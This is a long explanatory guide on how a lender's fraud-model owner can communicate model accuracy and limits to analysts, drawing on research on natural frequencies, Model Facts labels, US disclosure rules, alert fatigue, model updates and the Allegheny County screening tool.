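Most people cannot work out a PPV from percentages. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes a study in which 24 experienced physicians were told that 0.3% of people had colon cancer, and that a screening test detected 50% of cancers and gave a false positive for 3% of healthy people. Their estimates of the chance of cancer after a positive test ranged from 1% to 99%. The correct answer is about 5%. Another 24 physicians received the same information as natural frequencies, which are whole-number counts of people from one starting group, and 16 of them answered correctly.

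Larger bodies of evidence show a smaller benefit. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which about 4% of people solved such problems from percentages and about 24% from natural frequencies. Training and diagrams also help with either format.

Three-quarters of people still get the answer wrong when they are given counts (natural frequencies). Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many turn the counts back into percentages, probably because they learned to calculate that way at school, and then get the harder calculation wrong. In a trial with 329 medical and psychology students, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference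 tasks*, found that 36.2% calculated the PPV correctly from natural frequencies. The most common mistake was to give the sensitivity instead, which at the lender would mean believing that 80% of alerts were right.

In all these experiments, people had to do the arithmetic themselves, but the owner can do it once for the lender's analysts and tell them, "Of every 100 alerts, about 29 are fraud and 71 are honest customers." The research supports counts as the better format for people who have to calculate. It seems reasonable to use counts for the finished answer too, though these studies did not test that.

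The owner should also do the arithmetic for the analysts' most common checks. Suppose that employers fail to confirm the job in 40% of fraudulent alerts and 5% of honest ones. In a month, 320 frauds and 99 honest applicants would have unconfirmed jobs, so an unconfirmed job would raise the chance of fraud from 29% to 76%. Few people can combine two pieces of evidence like this in their heads. When Schulz and colleagues asked about a second positive test, only 4.9% of students answered correctly with natural frequencies, compared with 10.6% when the problem gave the starting risk as odds and each test result as a number to multiply the odds by.

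Absolute figures seem to work better than comparisons. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues showed clinicians descriptions of patients along with a model's predictions. The clinicians' own estimates improved more when they saw an absolute risk than when they saw only how the patient compared with a reference. So "9 in 100" is probably better for the nurse's alert than "a third of the usual risk". But the clinicians' decisions about palliative care referrals and advance care planning did not change.

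### Whether showing a model's confidence improves decisions

Many systems display a confidence figure with each answer, in the hope that people will rely on the model when it is likely to be right and on their own judgment when it isn't. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

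They found that people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, measured in standard deviations), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both. So a confidence figure, like the warnings in Cabrera's experiment, is probably most useful to someone who has another good way to judge the case.

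*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment that fits this explanation. People accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, as the designers intended. But their decisions were no better, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them.

Recent experiments have mostly found small benefits or none. When Kokje and colleagues added the similarity percentage to the software's verdict, 75 people matched faces 1.13 percentage points more accurately, and the gain came entirely from pairs where the software was right. In another of their experiments, with 94 people, it made no significant difference whether participants believed the software was 95% or 70% accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but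 after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to fraud work. In it, 373 members of the public judged statements, half of them containing lies, about events such as car accidents and surgery. Each statement came with a verdict from a fictitious AI on a sliding scale from "lie" to "truth", with more confident verdicts nearer the ends. The more confident a "lie" verdict was, the further people moved away from it. The extra room to move away from a verdict near the end of the scale can't fully explain this, because "truth" verdicts did not show the same increase in distance. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and dislike accusing someone of lying.

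This reluctance made the results worse. The more accurate version of the AI had an AUC of 0.90 alone, but people using it reached only 0.76. The same reluctance might do less harm at the lender, where 71% of alerts concern honest people. It would do the most harm in the top score band, where 70% of alerts are fraud.

Showing that a model is highly confident can also make people trust it too much. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found only two studies that had tested displaying an AI's certainty to clinicians. In one, the display improved diagnoses overall but made them worse when the AI was highly certain, possibly because of automation bias.

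The evidence is better for telling people how often the AI is wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had 175 students classify fictitious tissue samples with help from an AI that always got one type of sample wrong. On those samples, students given no accuracy figure made errors 29% of the time. The rate was 20% among students who had read that 80% of the AI's recommendations were correct, and 13% among those who had read that 20% were wrong. The difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant, and the clearest benefit over having no figure appeared only in the later half of the AI-assisted task. Still, it is easy to mention both the 29 alerts that are right and the 71 that are wrong.

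People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated AI if they find out quickly whether it was right. Li and Steyvers showed 200 people an AI's answers with its confidence, asked them to judge whether each answer was correct, and immediately told them whether it was. When the AI was overconfident, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first 10 trials to 87% in the last 10. When the researchers reversed the confidence figures, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern.

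*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the studies in Vaccaro's review and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people learned the outcomes. Results tended to be better in those conditions, by 0.34 standard deviations, but the plausible range ran from −0.01 to 0.69, and the studies differed in other ways too. Fraud analysts usually wait months to learn an outcome, and often never do. They are unlikely to discover on their own that a score of 82 means about 70%, so the owner has to work it out and tell them.

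### Date, sample and margin of error

An analyst can't judge whether "29 in 100" still holds unless she knows where it came from. The owner should give the months the applications arrived, the date their outcomes were last checked, and the number of cases behind the figure. The record should also include the model version and the threshold, because changing either changes the PPV. Analysts need only a short form, such as "800 of 2,780 alerts from March were fraud, as known at the end of September."

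The figure also needs a margin of error, because another month would have given a slightly different result. For a share *p* measured on *n* cases, an approximate 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) on either side. For small samples the Wilson method, which Schulz and colleagues used and which most statistical software includes, is more dependable. It gives these ranges for the lender:

| Figure | Cases | Result | 95% range |
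|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts that are right | 800 of 2,780 | 29% | 27% to 30% |
| Alerts that are right, short history | 50 of 545 | 9% | 7% to 12% |
| Frauds missed, short history | 50 of 100 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| Alerts that are right, a group with 20 alerts | 2 of 20 | 10% | 3% to 30% |

The range for short histories lies far below the one for all alerts, so the owner can be confident the difference is real. The group with 20 alerts is too small to support any advice. Combining several months would narrow its range, but the older cases may no longer represent current applicants. The margin covers only chance variation, not wrong labels or a new kind of fraud that appeared after March.

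### When nobody knows the true outcome

Every figure so far assumes that the lender eventually learns who was honest. For applicants it refused, it often doesn't.

Suppose the owner follows up 100 alerts. Analysts released 70, of which 4 proved fraudulent and 66 honest. They refused the other 30. The lender later obtained proof of fraud in 15 of those, for instance because the person named on the application had never applied, but the other 15 remain unknown. At least 19 of the 100 alerts were therefore right, and at most 34. The owner should report that range and the reason for it: "Between 19 and 34 of these 100 alerts were fraud. We don't know the exact number because we never learned whether 15 of the applicants we refused were fraudulent."

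Counting all 30 refusals as fraud would make the model appear more accurate whenever analysts followed it, even if they were turning away honest people. Leaving out the unknown cases gives 19 out of 85, or 22%, which is probably too low because analysts refused those applicants for looking suspicious. Thorough checks on a random sample of the unknown cases would narrow the range.

Unrecognised fraud distorts sensitivity too. If the lender recorded 50 of the 200 missed frauds as ordinary bad debt, the owner would calculate 800 ÷ 950 and report that the model catches 84% of fraud, when it actually catches 80%. It would be accurate to say that the model catches 84% of the fraud the lender knows about.

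For credit models the gap is larger, because a lender sees repayments only from people it accepted. A score may be well calibrated for them and badly wrong for the kind of applicant the lender usually refuses. Some lenders learn more by accepting a small random share of applicants just below the cut-off, or by checking with a credit bureau how refused applicants repaid loans elsewhere. A lender that has done neither should tell its underwriters that it tested the score only on people who received a loan and doesn't know how accurate it is for anyone else.

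## Writing the limits notice and putting it where decisions are made

The owner of the lender's model has to fit four limits, along with figures that show how often an alert is right, into a notice that a fraud analyst can read between two files. The owner also has to put the notice where the analyst will see it when making a decision. Hospitals have published more about this than lenders have, so most of the examples and evidence come from medicine.

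### Duke's Model Facts label

The best-known notice of this kind is Model Facts, a one-page label that Sendak and colleagues designed at Duke University for clinicians who make decisions with a model's help. They based its layout on product information for food, drugs and medical devices.

The label has seven main parts. The middle column below uses the fields in *Model Facts*, the current template from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI).

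| Part | What the developer fills in | Equivalent for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Name, locale and version | Model, hospital, dates of approval and last update, developer's phone and email | Fraud model, version 4, personal loans |
| Summary | A short description | Estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent |
| Mechanism | Outcome predicted, form of the output, time of prediction, inputs, source of the training data | A probability out of 100, calculated before anyone opens a document |
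| Validation and performance | Base rate, AUC, PPV and sensitivity for each group of patients tested | About 29 in 100 alerts are fraud |
| Uses and directions | Who should use the model, for which patients, and what they should do with the result | Analysts use it to decide how closely to check an application |
| Warnings | Risks, unsuitable settings, when to stop using the model | Do not use it to set credit limits |
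| Other information | Definition of the outcome, publications, trials, funding | A link to the full documentation |

The 2020 example, for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, carried four warnings. Clinicians should use the model only in settings where Duke had evaluated it. They should not use it after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in an intensive care unit without further evaluation. The model should not assign treatment automatically. A doctor can check most of these conditions from the patient's location and history, without knowing anything about machine learning.

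Sendak and colleagues note that publications about models rarely include directions for use or warnings. Without them, models do get misused. Mingels describes a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed curative treatment. Using it to decide patients' first treatment instead led to inadequate recommendations.

The performance section is less suitable for a score user. It includes the AUC, which is little use for judging a single alert. Duke's current template also includes the PPV at a sensitivity of 60%, meaning the share of alerts that would be right if the hospital set the threshold to catch 60% of cases. That allows a fair comparison between models, but it may not describe the alerts that staff receive. If the lender raised its threshold to a score of 20, the model would catch 610 of the 1,000 frauds with 1,380 alerts, so 44% of alerts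 would be right. An analyst who read 44% on the label would overrate her alerts, because only 29% are right at the lender's actual threshold.

Duke intended each hospital to have its own label, with results from its own patients, and to issue a new version when the model changed. DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* explains that the institute later added fields to meet a US rule. The new template has sections on steps taken to make the model fair and on monitoring after the hospital starts using it, neither of which was among the main parts of the 2020 label. Both are useful to a model owner, but the template now has more than 40 fields besides the performance table, and few clinicians would read that many during a shift.

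When Duke proposed the Model Facts label, nobody had tested whether it improved decisions. Sendak and colleagues said that it needed rigorous evaluation and that hospitals should not adopt it immediately. One example they drew on, the drug facts box, which summarises a medicine's benefits and harms, had already been tested in several randomised trials. Six years later, Mingels still described Model Facts as not thoroughly tested, and cited a study by Frey and colleagues in which people did not understand the label or its performance table. There still seems to be no trial comparing clinicians' decisions with and without the label.

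### Model cards and the CHAI template

Google introduced model cards, an older format, for developers. A card records a model's training data, intended uses and performance in one or two pages. It helps another developer decide whether to build on the model, but Mingels points out that it lacks practical guidance for someone treating a patient.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) combined the two ideas in its *Applied Model Card Template* (2024), an early draft. The template puts a phone number and email address for reporting problems near the top, which any limits notice could copy. It also asks the developer to interpret each test result alongside the figure, so that readers don't have to guess whether it is good. Other fields cover funding, security accreditation and whether insurers will reimburse the hospital. These would interest a hospital choosing a product more than a doctor using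 it.

Documentation can be incomplete even when a good template exists. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) compared the documentation for 12 models from Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, with the items listed in published reporting guidelines. The median model's documentation covered 39% of the applicable items. The study predates the US disclosure rule, so Epic's documents may have improved. A lender that buys a model should still expect gaps and ask the vendor to fill them before writing anything for analysts.

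### What clinicians ask for

Mingels showed a model card, a Model Facts label and a checklist for academic papers to the eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Dutch interviews. They liked the model card least and the first page of Model Facts most, but considered none of the three sufficient. The comparison was rough because everyone saw the formats in the same order. The researchers had also deliberately varied the layout, with bullet points in one, continuous text in another and a table in a third, so some people may have preferred a format for its layout rather than its contents.

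The clinicians' comments are more useful than the ranking. They wanted to know which patients the developers had trained the model on, so they could judge whether it suited the patient in front of them. One cited a model that did not apply to pregnant women or people with a body mass index over 30, and said such exclusions were easy to overlook in practice. The clinicians also asked for the size of the training data, which was missing from the Model Facts example.

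They wanted performance figures connected to the decisions they make, and some wanted to know when a result was good enough to act on. They welcomed warnings about limits and unsuitable uses. The AI experts added that developers often write these sections too vaguely, partly because a developer without clinical experience can't tell which errors are dangerous. The experts suggested writing the warnings with clinicians and watching for misuse in practice sessions.

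Both groups wanted the information inside the software they already used, with a short summary first and more detail for anyone who asked. Several clinicians said they and their colleagues would not have time to read much about a model.

The study recorded preferences and did not measure whether this information changed any decisions. Some of the requested information would also need adapting to help a fraud analyst. If she reads that the developers used 2 million past applications, she still won't know what to do with the nurse's file. It is more useful to tell her how often alerts on people like the nurse are right, and which documents to check.

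### The US disclosure rule and its removal

Since January 2025, a US federal rule known as HTI-1 has required this kind of information for some hospital software. Certified electronic health record software that offers a predictive tool must give users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, runs the certification programme, and hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

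These facts include who developed and paid for the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, its training data and its known risks. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that developers had to give users access to a plain-language description, but could put it on the screen, behind a further click or through a link. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the description to a nutrition label. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!"

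ONC's later HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. According to the National Law Review, both changes take effect on 28 December 2026. The rule keeps a requirement for user feedback, but only on "evidence-based" tools, a separate category from predictive ones.

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the changes as removing "burdensome and unnecessary requirements" and giving developers more time for what hospitals and doctors need. ONC removed the source attributes specifically because developers said most clinical users did not engage with them. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) adds that ONC thought the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration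 (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. When ONC proposed the change in 2025, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

Hospitals and clinicians objected that they would now have to vet AI tools themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Nonalgorithmic writes that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and that some said the main readers had always been the hospital teams that buy, approve and monitor software, not doctors at the bedside. Many of the tools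 also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

Commenters similarly complained that the rule as a whole moved work from developers to their customers. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports ONC's reply that customers were probably already paying for the functions it was removing from certification, and might now see what each one cost. The agency expects developers to spend their savings on new technology instead of cutting prices. It may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

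ONC's evidence is weak in that it came from developers, who bore the cost of the requirement, but it is plausible that busy clinicians seldom opened a list of 31 facts. The commenters were probably right too, since a buying committee needs details of the training data and test results that a doctor on a night shift does not. The lender should therefore keep full documentation for the owner and validators, and a separate short notice for analysts. If it buys its model, it should follow Nonalgorithmic's advice to hospitals and write the disclosures into the contract, with an update whenever the model changes.

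### A notice for the lender's analysts

This notice covers the four limits the owner chose, in fewer than 200 words:

> **Fraud score: read before deciding alerts**
>
> The score estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent. It does not show whether an honest customer can repay, so don't use it to set credit limits.
>
> Of every 100 alerts, about 29 are fraud and 71 are honest customers. At scores of 60 or more, about 70 in 100 are fraud.
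>
> The score leaves out documents and phone calls, so strong evidence from either should outweigh it.
>
> Give the score less weight if the applicant:
>
> - has under six months of credit history, like most people new to the country. About 9 in 100 alerts for these applicants are fraud. Check identity papers and ring the employer.
> - moved house in the past two months. The address record may be out of date. Ask for a tenancy agreement.
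>
> If an input looks wrong, such as zero account age for a long-standing customer, decide on the other evidence and press Report.
>
> These figures come from 2,780 alerts from March, with outcomes known by 30 September. The model is version 4, and this notice was updated on 5 October. For questions, call the fraud model owner on extension 4410.

The notice refers to "under six months of credit history" because analysts can see the length of an applicant's credit history on the screen, whereas the lender may not record when the applicant arrived in the country. Each warning about a type of applicant ends with a step the analyst can take to judge the case another way.

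Here is a bad notice for the same model. Every sentence in it could be true.

| Bad notice | Fault |
|---|---|
| "The FRD-4 gradient-boosted classifier achieves an AUC of 0.96." | Jargon, and a figure that does not help with a single alert |
| "It detects 80% of fraud with a false alarm rate of only 2%." | Readers may think 80% of alerts are right, when 29% are |
| "Performance may be reduced for certain customer segments." | Leaves out which customers, whether their scores are too high or too low, and what to do |
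| "Scores run approximately one point high in December." | Too small to affect a decision |
| "The model has not been validated for all possible uses." | Does not name the misuse that is likely, setting credit limits |
| "Users should exercise caution and consider all relevant information." | Applies equally to every file, so it changes nothing |
| "Users remain responsible for all decisions." | May protect the lender, but does not help the analyst decide |
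| "For further details, see the model documentation." | No link, date, version or contact |

Before issuing a notice, the owner should give it to two or three analysts with an old file, such as the nurse's, and ask them to explain what they would do. If they say her alert is 29% likely to be right, they have missed the line about short credit histories, and the owner should rewrite it or move it up. This test is worth doing because Frey found that people did not understand the Model Facts label.

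### Where to put the notice

The simplest choice is a standing page that analysts can open at any time. It has room for the whole notice and is useful to new staff, but analysts have to remember it exists and decide to open it. If ONC's account is right, most clinicians did not look at the source attributes available to them. Clinicians told Mingels that colleagues would probably ignore disclaimers or forget them by the time they used the model.

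A line beside the score avoids that problem. It suits information that applies to every file, such as "About 29 in 100 alerts are fraud." But in Behzad's study, accuracy figures beside the AI's answers made only a small difference. An analyst at the lender would also see the same line about 278 times a month, and might well stop noticing it.

The owner can instead show a warning only on the files it applies to. Software could add this message to any alert on a customer with a short credit history: "Short credit history. About 9 in 100 alerts like this are fraud. Check identity papers and ring the employer." It would appear on 545 of the 2,780 alerts, or two or three times a day for each analyst. Such warnings had mixed results in Cabrera's experiment. The clinicians in the Dutch interviews disagreed about pop-ups, and some expected people to tire of them.

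Research on hospital software supports that concern. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept an on-screen reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. The likelihood also fell by about 10% with each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats. The study was observational, so other differences between the visits may explain part of the pattern.

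If the lender displayed all four limits on every alert, an analyst would see 52 warnings a day, most of them repeating what she already knew. She would learn that ignoring them was safe, and would probably also ignore the one that mattered. Analysts should keep reading a message for longer if it appears only on affected files, includes what to do and needs no click to dismiss.

Some of the AI experts Mingels interviewed wanted to go further and block the model from scoring cases outside its scope. Clinicians were divided. One argued that a 72-year-old may be healthier than the model would predict from age alone, and that the doctor should decide. Blocking makes sense when a score is meaningless, such as when an essential input is missing. Blocking scores for customers with short histories would be a mistake, because an alert still raises the estimated chance of fraud from 1% to 9%.

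### Training with practice cases

People Mingels interviewed also suggested presentations, online courses and practice sessions. One clinician thought training would be easier to remember if doctors could use the model the same day. The best experimental evidence comes from the traffic-light study, in which lessons helped with the photographs but not with exam questions.

Practice cases can also give fraud analysts immediate feedback, which live cases seldom provide. Such feedback helped people in Li and Steyvers's experiment. The lender can use old applications whose outcomes it now knows. An analyst reads the score and the file, makes a decision, and then sees what happened.

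The owner has to choose practice alerts with a realistic share of fraud, because analysts who saw fraud in half of them would learn to expect far too much of it. A set of 20 alerts should contain about six frauds, in line with the usual 29%. A separate set of 11 alerts on people with short histories should contain only one. Each set needs some files in which the documents contradict the score, and one with a false input so that analysts practise reporting it. Cases that the lender refused without learning the outcome are no use, because nobody knows the right answer.

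No study has compared all these methods. The lender could run a small test by giving five analysts the message about short histories a month before the other five. During that month, each group would handle about 270 affected alerts, and the owner could compare how often the two groups checked identity papers and rang employers. This would show whether the message changed what analysts did, but finding out whether they made better decisions would take much longer.

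For now, a sensible arrangement is to put the 29-in-100 figure and a link to the full notice beside every score, add the short-history message only to affected files, and run a practice session before anyone starts using the model.

### When the model, the threshold or the data changes

A notice becomes misleading when it describes a system that the lender has since changed. Suppose the lender raises its threshold to a score of 20. The model itself is the same, but the analysts' work is very different:

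| | Current threshold | Threshold of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a month | 2,780 | 1,380 |
| Alerts that are right | 800 (29%) | 610 (44%) |
| Frauds missed | 200 | 390 |
| Frauds per 1,000 cases not flagged | 2 | 4 |

Before the change, analysts need to know that they will see about half as many alerts and that 44 in 100 will be fraud. Credit underwriters need a separate message, because an application without an alert will be about twice as likely to be fraudulent as before. The owner must also recalculate the figure for short credit histories, since "9 in 100" was correct only at the old threshold.

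Changes to the data can be harder to spot, because the screen may look the same. The switch to a faster feed of address records, for example, needs its own notice. If the link to the account system breaks, analysts need a temporary warning the same day, such as "Since Tuesday, account age has wrongly shown as zero for some customers. Ignore it until we tell you it is fixed." Once the link is fixed, someone has to tell the analysts, or they may go on ignoring a correct figure for months.

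A new version of the model can cause trouble even if it is better on average, because analysts have learned how the old one behaves. Suppose the developers finally collect enough applications from people with short credit histories and retrain the model:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts that are right | 800 of 2,780 (29%) | 820 of 2,600 (32%) |
| Alerts that are right, short history | 50 of 545 (9%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
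| Alerts that are right, longer history | 750 of 2,235 (34%) | 730 of 2,300 (32%) |

The new model catches more fraud and stops fewer honest people. But suppose the analysts had become so used to false alarms on customers with short histories that they released all of them. With the old model, they could have stopped at most 750 frauds a month. If they kept the same habit with the new one, they could stop at most 730, so the lender would catch less fraud despite having a better model. Real analysts would not release all of them, but the closer they came to doing so, the more of the improvement the lender would lose.

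Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. In their experiments, an update that made an AI more accurate could make people working with it less accurate, if the new version made mistakes where the old one had been right. They proposed measuring an update's compatibility:

Compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

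A value of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. For fraudulent applications at the lender, the value is at best 780 ÷ 800, or 0.975, because the new model misses at least 20 frauds that the old one caught among customers with longer histories. Bansal and colleagues also showed that developers can train a model to avoid new errors, usually by giving up some accuracy.

The lender can check for this before introducing an update. The owner runs both versions on the same past applications, lists the cases that only the new version gets wrong, and looks for something they have in common. If most of the 20 newly missed frauds involved customers who had been with the lender for years, underwriters would need to know, because those applications would no longer reach a fraud analyst.

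The change notice can be short: "From Monday, the fraud model will score people with short credit histories more accurately. About 30 in 100 alerts about these people will be fraud, up from 9. Stop giving their scores less weight." The last sentence matters most, because without it analysts will keep following outdated advice. The owner should update the standing page and the on-screen message at the same time, and repeat the practice session if the model's errors now affect a different group.

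Sendak and colleagues recommend numbering each version of a label and letting users see what changed. The lender should also keep the old notices with their dates. If a customer complains in March about a refusal in October, the reviewer can see what the analyst had been told when she made the decision.

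## Whether users notice wrong scores

The lender's notice warns analysts about faults the model owner already knows about. The owner relies partly on analysts to find new ones by noticing when a score looks wrong. The best evidence on whether they would notice comes from an American county whose child-welfare tool displayed wrong scores for months, and from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave doctors wrong advice. The county's staff dealt with the errors fairly well, but many of the doctors did not.

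### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. An underwriter at the lender might overlook a forged payslip because the application arrived without an alert. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. An analyst would make this error if she refused the nine-year customer because of his high score even though his identity papers were in order.

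People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and stop using a good tool after seeing it err. Each of the lender's analysts sees about nine false alarms a day, and an analyst who took every one as a mistake by the model could soon stop paying attention to its scores.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier research on automation bias, where people rely too much on a system, and aversion, where they rely on it too little. Complex tasks and time pressure may increase automation bias. People rely on a system less after seeing it repeat the same mistake, and letting them adjust its output can reduce their aversion. Most studies of automation bias involve diagnosis, where someone could in principle find out the truth at the time, while most studies of aversion involve forecasts, where even the best judge will often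 be wrong.

A fraud analyst's work is closer to diagnosis, because an applicant's papers are already either genuine or forged, while a credit underwriter forecasts whether someone will repay. Analysts may therefore be more prone to automation bias and underwriters to algorithm aversion, but the pattern in the research could also reflect which tasks researchers chose to study.

### The fault in Allegheny County

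Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for calls about possible child abuse and neglect. In August 2016 it introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each referral a score from 1 to 20. One model estimates the risk that a child will be removed from home, and another estimates the risk that the child will be referred again. The call worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the referral, and recommends whether to investigate. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool marks the investigation as mandatory, and dropping the referral requires a supervisor's approval.

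The software that collected the model's inputs wrongly returned zeros in place of real counts for some families, so the model could score a family with a long history as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores workers saw with those that corrected inputs would have produced. They studied 11,802 referrals in which the tool had displayed a score and the law left the decision to the staff. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were usually too low.

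| Referrals | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All those shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Those wrongly shown as mandatory | 57% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, which was too low | Almost 60% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, which was correct or too high | About 30% |

If workers had simply followed the score, the last two figures would have been about the same. The extra investigations also seem justified. Among investigated referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

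The workers took the tool into account. The county investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after introducing it, but the kinds of referrals it investigated changed. Among referrals whose correct score made an investigation mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The result for wrongly flagged referrals is much weaker than it looks because there were only 41 of them, according to a longer analysis under the same main title (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). The 95% range for the 57% rate is therefore wide, at about 42% to 71%, and includes the 66% for all flagged referrals. Workers may even have followed the wrong flags to some extent, because they seemed to investigate wrongly flagged referrals more often than similar ones without a flag. However, that difference (*p* = 0.02) did not meet the researchers' stricter standard of 0.01.

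### Correcting a case without noticing the fault

The workers could have produced the same results without suspecting that any score was wrong. Suppose the software shows a score of 13 for two families. One score is correct, and the other should have been 17, but the software missed several earlier referrals. A worker who reads both files will see more cause for concern in the second family's history, and may recommend an investigation without asking why the score was only 13.

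Fogliato and colleagues confirmed that the errors were not random, since other facts about the case partly predicted their size. Among referrals with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. Once investigated, these cases were also more likely to lead to services or a reopened case, so they were probably riskier than the correct score implied. The study is good evidence that workers used information besides the score, but it can't show that they knew the score was wrong.

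Some workers may have given little weight to scores in the middle of the scale. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in between. If Allegheny's staff did the same, a wrong score of 13 would have done little harm, but few people would have thought about it long enough to notice the error.

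### Possible reasons the workers did well

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several explanations, based partly on conversations with county staff. Workers could still open the administrative records, which contained the correct history even when the tool had read it as zero. Many had screened calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret those records without a score. They also had the authority to disagree with the score.

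The tool displayed only a score, without its inputs or an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that if workers had been shown the inputs, they might have noticed the false zeros and discovered the fault, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped reading the original records.

The study was retrospective, so the researchers could not remove one of these conditions and see what changed. But it covers real decisions about children, made in circumstances that nobody could ethically create for an experiment.

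A later study, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022), casts doubt on the explanation about experience. It compared 11 senior workers, who had screened at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool arrived, with 16 newer full-time workers and 49 temporary ones. The newer workers followed the score slightly more closely. For each extra point, their likelihood of recommending an investigation rose by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for senior workers.

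But all three groups compensated for the fault to about the same degree. When the displayed score was too low, senior workers were 14 percentage points more likely to recommend an investigation than for a similar referral with a correct score, compared with 15 points for newer workers and 14 for temporary ones. This is encouraging for an employer with high staff turnover, though the study measured what workers decided, not whether they were right.

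One reason may be that workers learned little from years on the job about which decisions had been mistakes. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that call workers did not normally learn what happened to a family after making a recommendation. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool. The lender's analysts have much the same problem.

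Staff may also have less authority to disagree in practice than on paper. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine Allegheny call workers and four supervisors. How much they relied on the tool depended partly on what they knew about a family that wasn't available to the model, but also on pressures and incentives from their organisation.

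### Scores that are too high

Allegheny's workers compensated much better for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova found that workers recommended investigating overrated referrals only about 4 percentage points less often than similar referrals with correct scores, and found no significant difference among non-mandatory referrals. The researchers suggest that workers worried more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family unnecessarily.

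De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study in which judges in Maryland had the opposite tendency when sentencing recommendations contained human errors. The judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh. People may resist errors in one direction better than in the other, and the direction seems to vary between jobs.

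There is serious reason to doubt that the lender's analysts will do as well as Allegheny's workers. The county's workers handled every referral, including those with low scores, but the lender's analysts see only applications at or above the threshold. If a fault makes a fraudulent applicant's score too low, the application will probably never reach them. Most of the errors they could notice are scores that are too high, the kind Allegheny's workers handled worst.

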